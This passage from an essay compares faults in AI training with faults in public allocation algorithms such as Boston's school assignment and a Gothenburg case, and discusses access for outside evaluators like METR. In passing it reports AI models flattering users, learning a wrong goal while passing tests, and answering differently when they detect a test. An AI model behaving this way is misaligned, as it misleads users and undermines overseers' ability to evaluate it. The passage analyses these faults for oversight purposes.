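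These incidents are a biased sample, however. Developers can be certain they have found a reversed sign once they look at the code, whereas a model that has learned to run right instead of seeking the coin may pass every test. Developers also choose what to disclose. The published cases therefore can't be used to estimate what share of faults in AI training are simple coding errors, but they are reason enough to check for such errors, since even large, well-funded companies still make them.

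A more serious objection is that the comparison encourages false confidence. In the allocation cases, someone with the rule, the code and the data could in principle work out who was harmed. The liver score failed its purpose even though its program was correct, but researchers could still calculate it for any patient. An AI developer, by contrast, could verify every line of reward code and still not know how the model will behave in a new situation. The developer can run the model on any question, but there are far too many possible questions to try them all, and the answers may differ when the model detects signs of a test.

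The two fields also differ in how quickly faults are found. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, while Boston's processing order went unnoticed for about thirteen years. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and many could recognise flattery. Training can also make a fault easier to notice, as it did with the goblins. But faults are found this quickly only when they are visible in ordinary conversations. The leaked reasoning persisted through several generations of Claude, and it mainly weakened the evidence that researchers use to look for other faults.

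AI faults can also persist when companies replace their models, which they do every few months. GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin fault before OpenAI had traced its cause, and Anthropic found leaks in one model after another. A fault can remain after the code that caused it is gone if developers train a new model on the old model's output.

The allocation cases offer the most practical guidance on access, because the outcomes in Gothenburg and Italy depended on who had to explain the program. AI developers have their own reasons for secrecy. METR had much greater access for another project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were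 redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

That is more than Kronblad got from Gothenburg, but readers still can't check how METR reached its conclusions. The Italian ruling against trade secrecy concerned the exercise of public power, so it doesn't apply directly to a private company training its own model. It would apply more readily if a public body used such a model to allocate school places or benefits.
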